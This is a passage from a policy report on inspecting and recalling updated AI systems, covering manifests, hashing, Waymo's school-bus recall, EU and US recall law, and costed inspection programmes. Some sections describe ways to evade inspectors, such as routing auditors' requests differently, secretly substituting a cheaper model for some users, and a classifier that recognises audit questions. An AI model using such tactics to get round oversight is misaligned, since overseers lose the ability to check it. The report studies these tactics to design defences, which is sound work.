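Repeating a test can also miss a real change that has since been reversed. If the developer added "severe" on Friday and removed it on Monday, a second test on Tuesday would find nothing wrong. The authority might then dismiss Saturday's alarm as noise, although patients had received bad advice all weekend. The authority should check the release record for Saturday even if the second test passes. With an automatic feed of release records, this takes a few minutes.

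### Matching the response to the finding

| What the authority finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A permitted configuration was missing from its list | Correct the list and close the case |
| The developer added a blank space to the prompt without reporting it | Correct the record and look for other unreported releases |
| An unapproved change could harm patients | Restore the approved component or restrict use at once |
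| The approved version itself has a dangerous fault | Restrict use until the developer has tested a fix |
| The developer hid a change | Impose a penalty, and consider suspending or withdrawing the approval |

Restoring the old prompt does not help patients the assistant has already sent to the waiting room. If the hospital stored the configuration code with each answer, it can search for 08be61c7 and contact everyone who received advice from that version.

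### Legal powers

Under the current text of its car approval law, the European Union (2024) requires carmakers to correct, withdraw or recall non-conforming vehicles immediately and to inform the approval authority. A *withdrawal* stops further supply, while a *recall* deals with products customers already have. If a national authority finds a serious risk, it must demand correction without delay. For other breaches, the carmaker gets a reasonable period to correct the problem, depending on how serious the breach is. The authority can restrict sales or order a recall itself if the carmaker does too little or the risk requires rapid action.

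The approval authority can also withdraw the type approval if production no longer conforms. If only one version of a vehicle loses its approval, the other versions of that type keep theirs. An approval becomes invalid if the maker obtained it by making false declarations or withholding data that would have led to a refusal. A similar rule for AI would deter developers from applying for approval without disclosing that their system routes inspectors' requests differently.

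In EU device law, the maker has a similar duty to correct, withdraw or recall a device that does not conform. The notified body can set a deadline for fixing the problem and suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate if the maker misses it. In the United States, makers start most recalls themselves, and a software correction can count as a recall even if the device never leaves the hospital. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and it can suspend or withdraw its approval of a high-risk device.

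The AI Act will give developers of high-risk systems the same basic duty. Its definition of a recall includes disabling a system, so an authority can recall a hosted service even though there is no product to return.

| | EU vehicles | EU medical devices | High-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a breach after an order | No delay for a serious risk, otherwise a reasonable period | A reasonable period that the authority sets | At most 15 working days |
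| Who can withdraw the approval or certificate | The approval authority | The notified body | The notified body, if the system needed one |
| Maximum fine | €30,000 per vehicle from the Commission; national penalties vary | Each country decides | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The higher of the two AI Act figures applies to larger companies, and the lower to small ones. A developer that gives authorities misleading information faces a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. These penalties will affect high-risk systems only once the postponed rules apply. Enforcement of the rules already in force began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, even though the model needed no approval.

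A developer that updates daily could release 21 versions in 15 working days. An order that names only one version could be obsolete before its deadline, so it should also cover later versions that contain the same change.

### A recall by software update

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can carry out a safety recall without moving its cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that could drive past stopped school buses. A routine software release had changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

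The feature that moved cars out of the way of buses was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. An inspector who looked for changes only in that feature would have missed the cause. Identifying the changed component therefore means comparing the whole release, not just the part that seems to have failed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the fault |
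| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. It owned every car, so there were no other owners to notify. The recall report reached the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) five weeks after the fix began to go out. The agency was already investigating and issued *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December. Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, also wrote to ask whether Waymo had developed a fix and whether it planned a recall.

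The fix may not have been enough. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining school bus incidents from January 2026, after every car had the new software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 9 November, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the first known incident in 2025 did not lead to a citation.

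A remedy is an update, so the authority should check it like any other. It should rerun the cases that failed, confirm that every server or vehicle has the new version, and keep watching for the same fault. Waymo's fix included other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses, which makes it harder to work out which change had which effect.

Until a fix is proven, an authority can restrict the system's use instead of stopping it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In June 2026, Waymo kept operating on surface streets after a recall over freeway construction zones, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). California barred Waymo's cars from freeways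 in November. Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls that followed concerned closed freeway lanes.

A hospital could send every message about chest pain to a nurse and keep using the triage assistant for sprained ankles. This works only if the fault affects only a recognisable kind of case. If the developer had retrained the weights, nobody could be sure that the advice on ankles was still sound.

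### When to avoid restoring the approved version

Returning to the approved version is often the quickest remedy, as it was for GPT-4o, but it can bring back a danger that was fixed after approval. Suppose the authority approved the triage assistant in January. In March, the developer closed a security hole that let attackers read patients' messages, and in the same release added the word "severe" to the prompt. Restoring January's version would correct the medical advice but reopen the security hole.

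The developer could restore only January's prompt and keep March's serving software. This is probably the best choice, but nobody has approved or tested that combination. If the manifest covers the serving software, the code for the whole configuration will match neither release. The developer should at least run the main safety tests and the chest pain cases before deploying the combination, and the authority should record it as a temporary configuration.

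A rollback can cause other problems. The old version may be unable to read records that the new one has saved, or may depend on a drug database that has since changed its format. If both versions are dangerous, the hospital should switch the assistant off and let nurses do the triage. The hospital needs a plan for this before it starts using the assistant, because it may not have enough nurses on duty at short notice.

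### Urgent fixes

EU medical device law normally requires a maker to report a safety correction before carrying it out, but in urgent cases the maker may act first. In the United States, a maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must report the correction within ten working days of starting it. Under FDA guidance from 2016, the maker need not report corrections for some security holes. To qualify, the maker must know of no serious harm from the hole, tell users about it within 30 days of learning of it, release a fix within 60 days, and belong to an organisation that shares information about such threats.

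These exceptions concern reporting. If the correction could significantly affect how well the device works, the maker may still need a new submission.

EU vehicle law is less clear about urgent fixes. A carmaker must correct a non-conforming vehicle immediately, but it must also tell the approval authority about any change to the information package, and the authority decides whether the approval needs an extension. The general rules on amendments contain no faster route for a fix that is both urgent and significant. In the United States, the maker doesn't need approval for the fix, and the reporting deadline runs from when it determines that a safety defect exists, so a report can come long after the software has changed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed in May 2025, covered only software older than a November 2024 release.

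There is a strong case for letting the developer of a hosted AI system patch a security hole first and report the change within a set time. Attackers can exploit a hole within hours, and the developer can often patch all its servers the same day. If it had to wait for consent, users would remain exposed, and the developer would be tempted to pass the patch off as routine.

The risk is that developers will call ordinary updates urgent, or release a hurried fix that causes a new fault. An authority could limit both risks with a few conditions:

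- The release contains only the fix.
- It passes a short set of safety tests that the authority and the developer agreed on in advance.
- The developer saves the faulty configuration before replacing it.
- The authority receives both manifests and the reason for the urgency within 24 hours.
- The full test results follow within ten working days, and the authority can then require a different fix.

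The 24-hour notice matters most for a service that changes daily, because up to 14 versions containing the fix could go out before the full results are due. The notice should be confidential at first if publishing it would help attackers. Auditors should also count urgent releases, because a developer that labels 20 of its 52 weekly releases urgent either has a serious quality problem or is avoiding review.

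### Retired versions, dependent customers and other hosts

A developer can restore the approved version only if that version still runs. Storing old versions costs little. A year of weekly releases, each with a new 400-gigabyte set of weights, would take up 20.8 terabytes, or about $420 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Keeping GPUs ready to run all 52 versions would cost far more. The developer could keep the approved version ready and store the others with their serving software.

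Storing the approved version's files does not guarantee that the developer can restore it, since new hardware may not run the old serving software. The authority should therefore ask the developer to practise, for example by restoring the approved version every three months and checking its answers to the reference questions.

Some customers may already rely on the unapproved version. Suppose an update made the triage assistant sort patients into five levels of urgency instead of three, and the hospital rebuilt its booking system around the five levels. A sudden rollback could stop the bookings. If the new version poses no serious risk, the authority can allow a few weeks for the rollback. But it should not approve the update just because customers rely on it, or developers would have an incentive to release updates before seeking approval. The developer should pay for the disruption. EU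 vehicle law sets a precedent, since owners get corrective measures free of charge and the maker must refund repairs they already paid for, up to the cost of the official repair.

Other hosts may keep serving a version after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock continued to serve it until August 2026.

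A host that still serves an older version can help a customer whose approval covers that version, but this becomes dangerous if the developer retired it because of a fault and the host doesn't know. A recall notice should give the reason and the hash of the faulty weights, and go to every host with a copy. Hosts should have to stop serving that version, just as EU vehicle distributors must stop supplying vehicles that they know do not conform. With open weights, the developer may not know who has copies and cannot get them back, so the authority has to publish the notice and order the hosts and hospitals it can reach to stop using the faulty version.

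## Inspection programmes for three rates of update

The right mix of checks depends on how often the developer changes the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the largest AI companies, suggests examining slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for anything that changes faster. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise holds that continuous assurance does not mean constantly rerunning every test.

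The three programmes below apply that idea to invented systems:

- an X-ray reader that flags collapsed lungs, runs on a server in each of 20 hospitals, and gets two updates and four security patches a year;
- a driving system that keeps and changes lanes on motorways in 50,000 cars, with an update and a patch every month;
- a general-purpose model that businesses use through an API (a programming interface), with new weights every week and a change to its prompt or filters every day.

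The third programme would need a new law, since no authority has to approve general-purpose models today.

| | X-ray reader | Driving system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at approval | Manifest, supported scanners, scores on 1,000 stored X-rays | Manifest for each computer in the car, permitted roads and speeds, results of track tests | Manifest, permitted configurations, sealed reference endpoint |
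| Allowed in advance | Retraining on similar images and support for new scanners, under a PCCP | Better recognition of road users, if it passes agreed tests; the safety filter is frozen | New weights that pass agreed tests; prompt edits outside the safety instructions; stricter filters |
| Release records that a person reads | All | All | All weekly updates and 55 of the 365 daily changes |
| Technical check | Nightly hashes; monthly run of the stored X-rays | Signed hashes from 60 cars a month; monthly track day | Attestation of every answer; weekly questions from 150 ordinary accounts |
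| Monitored in use | Confirmed cases and a sample of cleared scans | Collisions, emergency manoeuvres and distance driven, by version | Complaints, incidents and refusals, by version |
| Trigger for a halt | Unapproved weights or settings, or 30 misses in 200 confirmed cases | An unapproved change to the safety filter, or a serious crash that the system may have caused | An unapproved configuration answering customers, or a new dangerous capability |

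During a halt, the hospitals go back to having doctors read X-rays unaided, the carmaker switches off automatic lane changes, and the model's developer returns customers to the last version the authority fully reviewed.

### The X-ray reader and lower numerical precision

With only six releases a year, an inspector can read every record in full. Collecting enough confirmed cases is harder, so the hospitals pool theirs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) mentions an existing example of such pooling, ACR Assess-AI, which monitors imaging AI across several healthcare facilities.

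If the approved reader finds 92% of collapsed lungs and the 20 hospitals together confirm 200 cases a month, the reader would miss an average of 16 a month. The chance of 30 or more misses in a month is below one in a thousand if nothing has changed, so the halt rule would cause a false halt in fewer than 1% of years. The rule catches only large falls in the detection rate, so smaller ones need the slower test that pools several months of cases.

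Suppose the developer replaces the 16-bit weights with 8-bit ones on a Tuesday to save memory, without telling anyone. That night the authority's hashing program runs on each hospital's server. By Wednesday morning the inspector has 20 identical mismatches in the weights and no release record to explain them. The hospitals switch the reader off, restore the approved files and resume using it.

A less obvious method would be to leave the 16-bit file on disk and round the weights to 8 bits while loading them. The hash of the weights would still match, but the loading program or its settings would have changed, and the manifest covers those too.

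If the hashing program missed both, the stored X-rays would probably reveal the change within a month. The reader gives each image a score, and repeated runs of the same version on the same server should differ only by tiny rounding errors. Rounding the weights to 8 bits would shift many scores by more than that, even if no diagnosis changed and the confirmed cases revealed no difference.

### The driving system and a weakened filter

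The driving system's safety filter checks each manoeuvre before the car carries it out. The approved filter blocks a lane change that would leave less than two seconds to the car behind. In June the maker lowers the minimum to 1.2 seconds so that its cars spend less time waiting for a gap. The maker describes the update in the release record as "smoother lane changes" and decides that it does not affect the approval, so the RXSWIN stays the same.

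If the maker's register is accurate, a program that compares it with the approved manifest finds the new hash on the day of release. The approval lists the filter as frozen, so the maker's opinion that the change is minor does not matter.

If the register still shows the old hash, the authority has to find the change by checking the cars themselves. Inspectors take readings from about three cars each working day, at garages where owners have brought them for servicing. The programme goes beyond Regulation No. 156 by requiring each car to supply signed hashes of its software. If every car is getting the new filter, inspectors will find it the first time they check an updated car, probably within a few days. If the maker has sent it to only 5% of cars, 60 readings have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

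The monthly track day provides evidence that does not depend on hashes. Testers drive a second car up from behind so that a lane change would leave 1.6 seconds between the cars. The approved system waits, and the changed one pulls out.

Crash data would be a much worse way to find out. Suppose the 50,000 cars each cover 1,000 kilometres a month with the system switched on, and lane changes normally cause one collision per 10 million kilometres, or five a month across the fleet. If the weaker filter doubled that to ten, five extra collisions would have happened by the end of the first month, and the authority would still have only moderate evidence of a change, since an unchanged system would have ten or more collisions in about 3% of months.

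### The general-purpose model and a substitute for 2% of users

Because no authority could fully review a new model every week, the authority in this programme does a full review once a quarter. The developer keeps each reviewed version available for customers who need a reviewed model. The weekly versions released between reviews have provisional approval, provided they pass agreed tests that compare them with both the first approved version and the latest reviewed one.

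A program matches every daily change to its test report and runs a secret set of requests through the new filter. The set has to include harmless requests because a stricter filter can also do damage, such as refusing a nurse's question about an overdose. An inspector also reads 55 of the year's 365 daily records, about one a week on average, chosen at random. If the developer skipped its checks on 18 days that year, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of those days.

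If the developer starts sending the same 2% of users to a cheaper model, attestation should immediately expose the switch to any affected customer whose software rejects answers without a valid signature. A dishonest developer would therefore pick customers whose software ignores signatures. The authority's 150 test accounts should also ignore signatures, or the developer will have a reason to keep those accounts on the approved model.

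On Thursday each account asks 100 questions. Assume that the approved model gives an unexpected answer to 10% of them and the cheaper one to 40%, and that the authority flags any account with at least 25. An account on the approved model reaches 25 about once in 77,000 tests, which means roughly one false alarm in ten years of weekly testing. An account on the cheaper model reaches it more than 99.9% of the time. The chance that none of the 150 accounts belongs to the affected 2% is

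$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.048,$$

so the authority has about a 95% chance of finding the substitution on Thursday, three days after it began.

Repeating the test next week with the same accounts would add almost no information, because the same users are still affected. Adding 50 new accounts would cut the chance that the test includes no affected users to under 2%. If the developer instead diverted a random 2% of everybody's requests, the authority would need about 28,000 answers, or nearly two weekly rounds. The developer might be running a legitimate trial, so the inspector checks the list of permitted configurations before ordering a halt.

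These inspections fail if the developer can recognise the questions. Lu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits. It recognised at least 99.6% of further audits that used invented coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used new issues from real software projects. The authority should therefore base its questions on real customers' work, even though that takes longer than writing trivia questions.

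### Hours and money

The estimates below assume that an hour of staff time costs $150, including doctors and overheads, that a GPU costs $4 an hour, and that a full-time inspector works 1,600 hours a year. The hours in the table are also assumptions. The estimates exclude the original approval and the developer's own work.

| Work in one year | X-ray reader | Driving system | General-purpose model |
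|---|---|---|---|
| Release records read | 6 (52 hours) | 24 (528 hours) | 107 (734 hours) |
| Full reviews of a new version | None planned | None planned | 4 (1,600 hours) |
| Checks of the running system | 7,300 hash checks and 240 image runs, all automated | 720 cars and 12 track days (648 hours) | 52 rounds of account tests (520 hours), plus automated attestation |
| Reviews of results in use | 12 (168 hours) | 52 (416 hours) | 52 (1,040 hours) |
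| Alarms investigated | 12 (36 hours) | 24 (192 hours) | 100 (600 hours) |
| Audits of the developer | 1 (60 hours) | 2 (200 hours) | 4 (400 hours) |
| **Staff time** | 316 hours | 1,984 hours | 4,894 hours |
| **Computing and track hire** | $1,000 | $84,000 | $126,000 |
| **Total cost** | $48,000 | $382,000 | $860,000 |

Inspecting the X-ray reader takes about a fifth of one person's time. More than a third of that time is spent by doctors checking 2,400 cleared scans at three minutes each. For the driving system, the track costs $60,000 and simulations cost $24,000.

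The weekly account tests cost about $5,000 a year in fees if each account costs 67 cents to test, the price the inventors of knowledge boundary fingerprinting reported for one audit of GPT-6 Astra. The agreed tests on each weekly version make up $104,000 of the model's yearly computing bill, assuming they cost $2,000 a week. The sealed reference endpoint adds $17,000 if it runs on eight GPUs for ten hours a week. Leaving it on all year would cost $280,000, so the authority should switch it on only for tests.

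The largest uncertainty is how long each quarterly review takes. If each took 1,000 hours instead of 400, the model's total would rise to about $1.2 million.

There are few published figures to compare these with. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit, in which auditors also verify that the system they examine is the one deployed, might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. Those audits cover a company's wider safety and security practices, so the $860,000 here is plausible but may well be low.

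The cost of checking grows more slowly than the number of updates. The X-ray programme costs about $24,000 per planned update, and the model's programme costs about $17,000 per weekly version. The saving comes partly from automation and partly from giving each version less human attention.

### Pilots of continuous certification

The idea of a certificate that stays valid only while automated checks keep passing predates the current generation of chatbots. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a pilot in EU-SEC, a European cloud security project. The pilot covered two services through which banks and regulators exchange sensitive personal data.

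In this method, the company and an auditor first agree on what to measure, how often, and which results count as a pass. The auditor inspects the measuring software and records its hash. The software then sends evidence to the auditor at the agreed intervals, and a certification body issues or revokes the certificate in a public register. If the company changes the scope or the measuring software, the auditor has to repeat the verification.

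The cloud pilot ended with a certificate, which showed that the automated process could work. But the pilot covered only selected security requirements, and Knoblauch and Großmann do not report trying to get a forbidden change past the process. For machine learning, they had built only a technical demonstration by 2023 and planned a pilot on image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure.

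ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has since turned the method into a technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). It describes a "living certificate" that a certification body's computers could renew or revoke automatically. The AI Act does not require this. The certificate relies on the developer to send honest evidence, so it still needs outside checks like the account tests above.

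Two invented examples show how the specification would work. An assistant that summarises customer support tickets is checked weekly and at each release, and passes if no more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data. A sales forecasting program is checked daily for whether its incoming data still resemble its training data. It fails if the difference exceeds the limit for three days, and the developer then has until the following week to retrain it.

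The second example uses the *population stability index*. If $p_i$ is the share of cases in category $i$ in the training data and $q_i$ is the share now, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

ETSI sets the limit at 0.20 and cites a common rule that an index below 0.1 counts as stable. That rule would be a poor choice for the X-ray reader, because the index would be only 0.08 if the share of scans the reader flagged doubled from 10% to 20%. An automated certificate is reliable only if its thresholds suit the product, so someone who understands the product has to set them.

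Other projects are at an earlier stage or less continuous. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, describes a project, CertifAI, that plans to demonstrate continuous certification on systems such as autonomous maritime drones and railways. The UK's AI Airlock has tested change plans and monitoring but does not issue certificates. According to the MHRA, the Airlock's first pilot showed the need to monitor both changes in a product's performance and whether users rely on it too heavily. Checking hashes and accuracy scores would not reveal such over-reliance.

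Companies can already get a certificate called AIUC-1 for AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance says the certificate requires attempts to break the agent every quarter and a review of the company's controls every year. An agent that changes weekly would go through about 13 versions between quarterly tests. Zeltser objects that the company seeking the certificate chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor, and that the certificate's owner, not an independent body, accredits the auditors. An approval authority could adopt the quarterly tests but should choose the agent and the auditor itself.

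### Objections about burden and capacity

The costs above are substantial, and a developer's own preparation could easily double them. But $860,000 is little per customer for a model that thousands of businesses use, and much of the automated work needs to be set up only once. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects automation to lower audit costs but warns that rising stakes may require more computing, which could cancel the saving.

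The full programme would be harder to justify for a chatbot that recommends films. An authority should reserve it for systems whose failures could seriously hurt people.

**Delay to safety fixes.** None of these programmes requires full approval of every release. Developers can release an urgent fix first and send the authority the records within 24 hours. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, argues that a system that must be recertified from scratch after every patch cannot keep up with weekly updates, which is a good objection to requiring full approval each time.

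Ordinary improvements are harder to handle. A customer who accepts only fully reviewed versions of the general-purpose model may wait up to three months, plus the review time, for a better one. Some of the delayed improvements will make the model safer. The authority can bring a review forward when the benefit is large, but it cannot remove the delay without giving up the review.

**Small developers.** A company that sells the X-ray reader to 20 hospitals could spread the $48,000 across them at about $2,400 each. With only two customers, the figure would be over $20,000 each, because reading records and auditing the company take about as long however many hospitals use the product. A company of six people may also lack what ETSI's specification requires: monitoring infrastructure, an AI training programme for staff, a named person responsible for each system's risks, and people who understand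 both AI and compliance.

The authority can supply some of this, including the hashing program, the stored X-rays and a standard set of measurements. ETSI notes that companies can often adapt measurements designed for one system to similar ones. The authority could also charge fees in proportion to sales, with larger developers or taxpayers covering the difference. It should not skip the checks for small companies, because a collapsed lung missed by their software is just as dangerous. Small developers can keep their costs down by releasing fewer updates.

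**Too few experts.** The British health technology association ABHI told the MHRA that it needs to build leadership, workforce capacity and capability to meet the government's plans. The hours above give an idea of the scale. An authority responsible for 500 products like the X-ray reader, 50 driving systems and 10 general-purpose models would need

$$\frac{500 \times 316 + 50 \times 1{,}984 + 10 \times 4{,}894}{1{,}600} \approx 191$$

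full-time staff. They would have to include radiologists, vehicle engineers and people who can read a routing rule and see what it is for. AI companies pay such engineers far more than most governments do.

Sharing the work is the most realistic answer. Countries that accept one another's vehicle approvals already avoid repeating the same tests, and they could divide up AI services in a similar way. Accredited private auditors could read most of the release records and run the routine checks. The authority would still need a small expert team of its own to choose the samples, decide when to halt a system, and repeat some of the auditors' work, because it could not otherwise tell whether the audits were careful.
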